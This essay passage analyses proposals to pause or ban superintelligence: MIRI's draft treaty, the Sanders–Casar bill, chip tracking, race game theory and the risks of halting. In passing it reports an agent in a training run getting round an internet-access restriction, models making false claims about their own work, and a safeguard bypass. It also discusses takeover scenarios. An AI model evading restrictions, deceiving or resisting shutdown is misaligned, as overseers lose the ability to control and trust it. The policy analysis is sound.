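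Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he wrote in *Time* magazine that a moratorium on large training runs had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted to shut down all the large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. He said countries that agreed to this should be willing to destroy a data centre elsewhere by airstrike, even at the risk of war. His reason, as he had argued in *AGI Ruin*, was that the first serious failure would probably kill everyone.

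Shutting down the clusters would have stopped much more than the training of new models, since companies also use them to run existing models for customers. Yudkowsky was willing to consider one exception, for systems that learn only from biological data and never reach the point of talking or planning. He said he would drop this exception if it complicated the negotiations.

He also wanted a ceiling, falling over time, on the compute anyone could use to train an AI system. A fixed ceiling gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, after four years a developer can match a training run of 10^24 FLOP with about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 81 over those four years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

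### A prohibition that could end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) reported more than 30,000 signatures within days, including those of Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

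The Mindplex article condemns the statement as an outright prohibition and a futile attempt to halt technological progress. Calling it an outright prohibition leaves out the statement's conditions. Someone who wants a friendly superintelligence but thinks nobody yet knows how to build one could sign without giving up that goal.

Both conditions have to hold, so the prohibition would stay if 95% of the relevant scientists thought a design was safe but most of the public did not want it. The signatories therefore give the public a say over whether to build even a safe superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky in 2001 was mainly concerned with whether its builders could make it safe. If Irving is right that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work, the first condition is far from being met.

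The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how to measure public support. A vote in one country would not settle the matter for people elsewhere, who would also be affected by a superintelligence. The statement also sets no compute limit and no penalties. A company could train a frontier model ten times larger than its last one and plausibly say that it was not yet developing superintelligence.

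The institute has since become more specific. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country in September 2026 to require AI companies to get a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it. He also wanted countries to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, bar companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements from their markets, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He would keep AI tools that people can control, including those for science and medicine.

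Of these demands, the halt to recursive self-improvement would affect the leading companies most directly, because they already use AI for part of their research. Regulators might allow this, cap it or forbid it, depending on how they define recursive self-improvement. If they banned AI from writing any of its successor's code, the companies would have to change how they work now. A ban that covered only AI that develops its successor without human help might not affect anyone yet.

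### MIRI's draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by a team at MIRI led by Aaron Scher, describes how a worldwide halt might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. The agreement would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk.

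Its central clause limits the compute that goes into training a model:

| Compute for one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Legal if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. The limit would allow about three times the compute used for GPT-3, but only about a twentieth of that used for GPT-4. Because algorithms have improved since 2020, a model trained at the limit would be considerably better than GPT-3.

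A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. Without it, a company could take a frontier model from before the agreement and keep making it more capable, for instance by rewarding successful attempts at programming tasks. Each round of training might use too little compute to exceed the main limit.

To check the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a declared facility, where monitors could check how it was used. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. The coalition would also track new chips as they leave the factory.

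An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the prohibited level. This helps explain the figure of 16, since a university or small company could own such a cluster without being able to train anything very dangerous on it, at least with present algorithms.

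But if someone linked a hundred of these clusters over the internet without losing efficiency, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, such as finding more efficient training algorithms, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as finding ways to train one model on many scattered computers.

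This clause returns to Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge, though for a narrower purpose, and it is the most intrusive part of the draft. Inspectors can count chips, but an algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and on a laptop. Scher and colleagues would rely on measures such as interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The clause is hard to do without because a compute limit would become less effective every year if research were unrestricted, for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

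If a country suspected an undeclared data centre, it could use its own intelligence services and request an inspection at short notice. Members could respond to a violation with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, disable or destroy the facility. Destroying facilities is the part of Yudkowsky's 2023 demand that drew the most criticism.

The draft is milder than Yudkowsky's original demand to shut down the big clusters, because people could keep using existing AI applications that the coalition considers safe. They could also train small models freely. Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

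### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, have since proposed a halt in the US Congress. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk reports that it was introduced on 3 September, but Sanders's release from that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*.

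Nobody in the United States could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. This ban would be permanent, unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement. Even if scientists agreed one day that they could build a superintelligence safely, Congress would have to pass another law to allow it.

The bill's sponsors have described the AI they want to ban in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the announcement, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the bill's introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". The bill itself is closer to the press release.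 *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

Both versions also cover a machine that could disempower humanity, however narrow its abilities. To see how much the wording matters, suppose there are a hundred kinds of intellectual work:

| Machine | September summary | September press release | 2025 statement |
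|---|---|---|---|
| Equals human experts at 40 kinds of work, worse at the rest | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Beats experts at 60 kinds, worse at the rest | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Good only at hacking and biology, but able to disempower humanity | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Far better than everyone at all 100 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The answers in the first two rows depend on comparing the machine with experts, but neither version makes clear whether "human" means an expert or an ordinary adult. Frontier models already outdo most adults at programming, translation and mathematics. If the standard is an ordinary adult, the summary's wording might well cover models that companies were selling when the sponsors wrote it. The press release's wording might not, because it requires a model to exceed people in most domains, not just many. Even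 so, it would cover machines well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

The narrower wording is easier to defend in court and less likely to outlaw existing products, but it may take effect late. A machine that equals human experts only at AI research would not be superintelligent under the press release's first test, yet it could start the feedback that Good described.

Another weakness of banning a level of ability is that developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. The Act would therefore also impose an immediate interim pause on work on advanced AI systems. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan, who cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary.

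The pause's compute threshold is ten times MIRI's limit but about half the estimate for GPT-4. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2023, a developer in 2026 could stay just below the threshold and still train a model that would have taken about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 2023, more than ten times the GPT-4 estimate. So the pause would stop the largest new training runs but still allow models better than GPT-4.

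The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to have solved the alignment problem. A government that wanted AI to move quickly could staff the department in a few months and write lenient rules, but the pause could also last for years if the government neglected the department.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from a new department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down.

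It would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". This makes sense for a machine only slightly better than people in most fields. But if the machine were the kind Good had in mind and had any reason to stay switched on, the order to destroy it would probably come too late.

Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But Stan describes a system's ability to change itself as a warning sign to watch for.

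Banning a characteristic has very different practical effects from treating it as a warning sign. Some current models have made false claims about their own work, so a strict ban on systems capable of deceiving people might cover models already on sale. If deception were only a warning sign, the department could let a company keep such a model while trying to fix it.

A person who breaks or tries to get around the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk says would force it to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. A company might find a fine worth paying for a machine that could earn trillions of dollars, but dissolution would prevent it from collecting the profits.

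The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, coordinate with its allies, and use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it. The domestic ban would not depend on these efforts. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States and China would accept the limits together.

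Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Developers could keep building systems that stay below the compute threshold, lack the listed dangerous abilities, and do not outperform people in most fields.

Some AI company employees support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the proposal, even if it never becomes law, is a sign that Sanders thinks there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

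Both versions were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, according to Landes. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could also veto it.

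### Slowing down without a ban

Many people who want slower AI progress do not want to prohibit anything. In July 2026, for example, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the most capable systems to advance more slowly, but did not ask for a ban on superintelligence.

Amodei took up the idea in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on how fast to advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

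The evaluators could tell outsiders how capable the unreleased models are and how much of the research AI is doing, but this would not slow development by itself. Coordination on pace would slow it more directly, but is harder for a company to start alone, because the first company to slow down may lose its lead. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also violate antitrust law unless the government approves.

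Under Amodei's proposal, every kind of AI would remain legal, including superintelligence. A company could still build it, but later and with outsiders watching. This avoids having to define a banned kind of AI, but someone would still have to set the pace of development and check whether companies kept to it. A limit on the growth of training compute would be fairly easy to state. Enforcing a limit on how fast algorithms improve would require much the same access to research that makes MIRI's draft so intrusive.

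A slowdown also helps only if it slows safety work less than it slows AI progress. Suppose superintelligence is four years away and alignment needs six more years of work at the present rate. Halving the pace of AI progress would give researchers eight years, which is enough. But if they rely on increasingly capable AI systems to do that work, as the leading companies plan to, slower AI progress could slow them too. If their pace also halved, alignment would take twelve years and still come too late.

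## Could a halt be enforced, and for how long?

In his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued against relying on a halt. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some work if one capable group carries them out, some need a majority of voters or countries, and some fail if even a few people refuse. He thought a strategy that needed a majority could work, given decades, but one that needed everyone was unworkable. A halt seemed to need everyone, because any group that carried on could still build a superintelligence. Friendly AI needed only one group, provided that group finished first.

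The reply is that a halt needs cooperation only from those able to break it. In 2008 nobody knew how much compute a dangerous machine would take, but frontier models have turned out to take an enormous amount. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Only a few companies can do this, nearly all of them in the United States and China. A halt would then need enough support inside both governments and a way for each to check on the other. That is hard to get, but it is much less than unanimity. Yudkowsky himself now wants a halt. The reply works only while frontier training takes this much compute.

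### The race as a game

Suppose two countries can each pause or race, and each scores the outcome from 0 to 4. The winner's machine may also kill everyone, which scores 0. The table shows what one country can expect, depending on how likely it thinks that is:

| What happens | No chance that winning is fatal | 40% chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.4 | 0 |
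| Both race | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| It pauses alone | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

If winning is safe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other pauses, and 2 rather than 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what Good had in mind when he blamed international competition.

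If both are certain that winning is fatal, neither gains anything by racing, and both do best if they both pause.

In the middle column, each country should do what it expects the other to do. If the other pauses, pausing is worth 3 and racing 2.4. If the other races, racing is worth 1.2 and pausing 0.6. With these numbers, a country should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. Inspections can therefore change the outcome by giving each side reason to believe that the other has paused.

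The game changes from the first kind to the second once the chance that winning the race is fatal passes 25%. A bigger prize raises that threshold. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance would have to exceed 70%. Both governments also have to believe the chance is above the threshold. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 50%, the first will still want to race.

Cooperation is possible even in the first column if the game repeats. A country that cheats gets 4 once, but if the other country then races too, the cheater gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. After three rounds it is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday use this argument in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* to claim that a pause could last. But the argument assumes there will be later rounds. If one successful breach produces a superintelligence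 that ends the game, nobody can punish the breach afterwards, so the other country has to detect it and respond before it succeeds.

How much the United States would lose by pausing alone depends on how quickly China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, but the Chinese companies save time by following them, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow in this way. An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

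This is a good argument that the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead. It doesn't apply to a halt of many years, because a country seven or even fourteen months behind would eventually catch up.

### Finding the chips

Frontier AI chip production depends on a few companies, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets their mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a secret delivery would be difficult. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms supply that memory.

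New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that chips companies have already bought are harder to track. Fithian answers that these chips are expensive and leave long paper trails. A business that buys $10 million of computers will normally report the purchase to the tax authorities because this saves it a lot of tax. An army that wanted to hide its chips would have no such reason to report them.

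Large data centres are also hard to hide. A hundred thousand AI chips draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and turn nearly all of it into heat. Satellite images can show the buildings, the power lines and the cooling equipment.

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to determine what its chips are doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a small group can answer users' questions, so inspectors might limit the connections between groups. Chips could also be designed to report how they are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses mechanisms that could confirm how much compute a job used without exposing private details, and how someone might attack those mechanisms. Much of this still needs research, and Fithian admits that the verification tools will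 take time to become reliable. But inspectors would only have to catch cheating on the scale needed to train a better frontier model, not every small experiment.

### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a report on what they call a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models, for example to answer a question. The pause might last about ten years.

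The plan depends on a difference between training and inference. Training repeatedly calculates how each weight contributed to the model's errors and then changes it, while inference only reads the weights. An inference chip can therefore leave out operations that training needs, or even have the weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one that is out of date when the next model comes out, a problem that a pause would remove.

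Restricting the new chips to approved models matters because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute for inference, as the model attempts tasks. If a cheater could load any model onto the chips, they could run those attempts there while a few hidden training chips updated the weights. A chip with fixed weights would be much less useful for this.

The existing training chips would remain a problem for years. Owners would have to register them and accept monitoring until inference-only chips replaced them. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of these chips. He co-wrote the report and campaigns for a pause, so it would be valuable to have someone outside the team check this figure.

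Krueger also says the plan works "without trusting China". That is true in that inspections would replace trust, but China would still have to take part. Holliday says the report studies only a plan in which both countries want to pause if they can be confident the other is pausing. He thinks the United States could stop alone for a while, which might encourage China to join, but that the full ten years would need both countries.

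Eichengreen and colleagues raise two more difficulties in their article, which Mint printed in English. Companies whose models are on the approved list could become privileged monopolists. Scientists would still need to train some models, so the article suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training chips for declared and open work. Inspectors would then have to judge research projects as well as count chips.

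### How long the margin would last

The main technical objection is that better algorithms weaken chip controls, just as they weaken a fixed limit on training. Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that any compute that escapes control becomes increasingly potent.

Let M be the margin, meaning how many times more compute a cheater needs than it can secretly gather, and let g be the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The margin lasts for:

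years = log(M) / log(g)

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | A tenfold margin lasts | A thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Its range was 5 to 14 months, and the sixfold rate is slightly faster than halving every 5 months. The 1.5-fold and tenfold rates are the lowest and highest estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The sixteenfold rate is higher than all of these estimates and only shows what would happen if they were too low.

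Locating 99.9% of AI chips may leave a margin much smaller than a thousandfold. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and training a model clearly better than Astra takes 200,000 of them. The unlocated 0.1% would be 20,000 chips. If one country held them all, it would have a tenth of what it needed, and at the threefold rate that tenfold margin would last about two years.

However, all these rates come from years when companies were rapidly hiring researchers and buying chips. A halt would slow algorithmic progress, because it would end most large experiments and make better training methods much less profitable. Many past improvements also seem to help mainly in large training runs, so a cheater with 20,000 chips would gain less from them. MIRI's draft agreement would also ban algorithmic research.

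We can only guess how much progress would slow. A tenfold margin would last ten years only if the compute needed fell by no more than about a fifth each year. A thousandfold margin would last that long even if the compute needed halved every year. Eichengreen and colleagues say their claim of "a decade or more" depends on how fast training efficiency improves.

People could still use the AI systems that existed when the halt began to look for better algorithms, which could shorten the time a cheater would need to build superintelligence. *AI breakout time* argues that the starting point matters because more capable systems would speed up a cheater more. A halt that begins earlier, when systems are less capable, would probably last longer.

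The number of chips can also grow during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a case in which both countries keep building data centres while holding AI at the level of top human experts. If a secret project would take eighteen months with a country's present chips, it might take about six with three times as many. The other side would then have much less time to notice and respond. The hardwired pause has an advantage here, because the new chips could not train AI models.

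According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today but could become feasible as the legal limit on training runs falls, because simpler chips would then be enough for an illegal run. So a halt could probably last for some years, but sustaining it for decades would take strict control of research as well as chips.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Despite their deep distrust of each other, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty and let inspectors watch.

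The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in several ways. A bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or considerably more enriched uranium, whereas the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year. A country that hid a few missiles gained little, because the other side kept enough of its own to retaliate, but one hidden superintelligence might be decisive. Governments also owned the missiles and made no profit from them, while companies develop AI for profit. Even nuclear arms control has a mixed record. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

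Treaties are also slow. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, whose company, Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators, calls an AI treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes a two-thirds vote. The two presidents could agree informally without the Senate, but a later president could drop the agreement just as easily.

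The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest precedent for what Joy wanted, since it bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989. An AI treaty without inspections would likewise be worth little.

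Training a frontier AI model should be easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory, because it needs chips from Taiwan and the laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. But the countries and companies that would have to stop have far more reason to cheat, because AI is worth trillions of dollars to them. Biological weapons are hard to control in battle, and the United States gave them up partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for them.

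### Sabotage instead of agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a race without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a country that sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI to sabotage the rival's project. The country could start with spying and cyberattacks that quietly ruin a training run, then go on to attack power plants or data centres. If every country knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

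In the game, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If it succeeds half the time and leaves the racer with nothing, racing alone is worth 2 in the first column instead of 4, less than the 3 from pausing together. The threat of sabotage could therefore support a pause even between governments that don't believe superintelligence is dangerous.

The Cold War comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, based on intelligence reports about what a rival is training. A country could start a war over an ordinary model by acting too early, or act too late to prevent a superintelligence. Destroying a data centre also only delays a project. The country would need to know where the rival's chips are and how they are being used, which is most of what it would learn from an inspection system.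 So sabotage works better as a penalty for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one. MIRI's draft already allows attacks on facilities as a last resort.

### The political record to December 2026

The leading companies paused some of their work in 2026, for weeks at a time. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It had resumed training by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Later that month, after an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

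Anthropic's record shows how the race affects a company that says it wants to slow down. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, which is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research runs continued, and he said the company would extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along by then. He also called for federal legislation, because voluntary steps do not bind everyone.

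These pauses are evidence that a company can survive a short pause, but not that companies would pause together or for years, since each company set its own terms and could resume whenever it chose. *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed a stronger scheme, provided antitrust law allowed it, in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails.

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he dismissed the risks and said that the United States had to stay ahead of China. According to a statement from Aguirre's institute, he went to the United Nations the same month and rejected any international scheme to govern AI, just after 22 other countries had declared there that AI must stay under human control. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an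 outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

His administration has nevertheless kept a frontier model off the market. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable was offline for at least a week, and *AI #173* reports that the administration required Anthropic to block a method of bypassing the model's safeguards before it could return. This didn't stop the training of new models, but it suggests that the government can act quickly when it wants to.

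After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures. In the game above, this preparation would be useful even before either side decides to pause. But neither government has so far agreed to slow AI development by regulation.

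According to Common Dreams, Sanders wants the new Democratic majority in Congress, which takes over in January 2027, to stop new data centres, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It is unclear how many Democrats would vote with him and Ansari. If the president vetoed a ban, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

Krueger reads the November elections as a demand for a pause. Of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry. But people may vote against a data centre because they fear higher electricity bills, and would accept it elsewhere.

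Polls are more direct, but their results depend heavily on the question. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to outlaw anything. A 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute came closer to the proposals. A combined 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a prohibition. Krueger cites a poll in which most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, supported a pause by American companies alone until Congress acts. None of these polls measured what people would give up for a halt, or whether they would still want one if China refused.

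Opinion could change quickly after a disaster. Harris and his brother Edouard expect a deadly AI incident, an "AI Chernobyl", to bring Trump and Xi into direct talks. They also say the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped. Frightened leaders could agree to a halt in a day, but registering chips and training inspectors would take much longer. Governments that want the option of a halt would therefore have to start this work before they need it.

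## Which course carries the greater risk?

Preparing for a halt is worthwhile only if a halt might be the safer course. Either course may fail. Nobody has a strong argument that companies can build a friendly AI in time, and a halt might hold for only a few years.

### How building can go wrong

The worst failure is a superintelligence with the wrong aims that people cannot stop. It might kill everyone, although Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that outcome is far from certain. Or people might survive but have no say in their future, under a machine that prevents them from correcting its makers' mistakes.

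A machine that does exactly what its owner wants could be nearly as bad. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. An obedient superintelligence could replace these people, so the company or government that owned it might seize power and never have to give it up. A machine friendly in Yudkowsky's sense would refuse to help its owner seize power, but the owner would have to want a machine that could disobey.

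### How a halt can go wrong

A halt might stop only the developers who comply with it. Bostrom warns that the work could go underground or move to less cooperative states, which would leave the least careful developers in the lead. If the rules exempted national security, armies would take over the research, and they would face less public oversight and have more interest in destructive uses.

The end of a halt could also be dangerous. Suppose companies stop training frontier models for five years while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. When training resumes, each chip can do the work that 243 did before the halt. Developers could then make years of progress in one step, and nobody would have had experience with the systems in between. MIRI's draft agreement would also ban research on better algorithms to prevent this.

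But enforcing a ban on research could make a halt oppressive. In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith says that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be much scarier than controls on chips. Some opponents of a global pause fear it would lead to a permanent world tyranny. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their book's website, in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, that banning one more technology would no more bring totalitarianism than nuclear treaties did. They say a ban would not have to be very invasive today, because frontier AI takes so many specialised chips, but that in ten years a laptop might be enough if chips and algorithms keep improving. Their reply is good for a halt that starts soon and controls chips well, but weaker for a long halt with poor chip controls.

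*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that if rules exempt a few trusted developers, only groups rich enough to train powerful AI or unscrupulous enough to steal it would have it, and they could become more powerful than any state. This is an argument against licensing a handful of companies, but it doesn't apply to a halt that binds everyone, unless the enforcers keep building powerful AI.

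Even a halt that works perfectly has drawbacks. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. It might also make people much richer. Good feared in 1965 that humanity would not survive its other problems without an ultraintelligent machine. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would still threaten people during a halt. A temporary halt could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may decide that today is too soon.

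Attempting a halt can be worse than not trying, because if the halt collapses, the race would resume with less trust. Suppose building now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a halt that holds would cut the risk to 10%, and one that collapses would raise it to 25%. Leaving its other drawbacks aside, attempting a halt is then the safer choice if it has more than a one-in-three chance of holding. If a collapse would raise the risk to 40%, the halt would need more than a two-in-three chance.

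### What experts expect

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the people invited took part.

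In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the risk of extinction alone. AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause it by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed.

Both results are several years old and predate the models and incidents of 2026. Neither separates the risk of racing from the risk of halting, which a choice between them requires. Krueger's estimate does assume a course of action, though it is only one campaigner's judgement. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

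### A break-even example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of saving everyone then alive from death by ageing and disease. About 0.75% of people die each year, or 60 million out of 8 billion. If people launch the superintelligence today, it will save 6.4 billion of them on average. If they wait a year, 7.94 billion will still be alive, and an 80.6% chance of success would save the same number on average. A year's delay therefore saves more people on average if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points.

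In general, if p is the chance of disaster and d is the share of people who die each year:

cut needed = (1 − p) × d / (1 − d)

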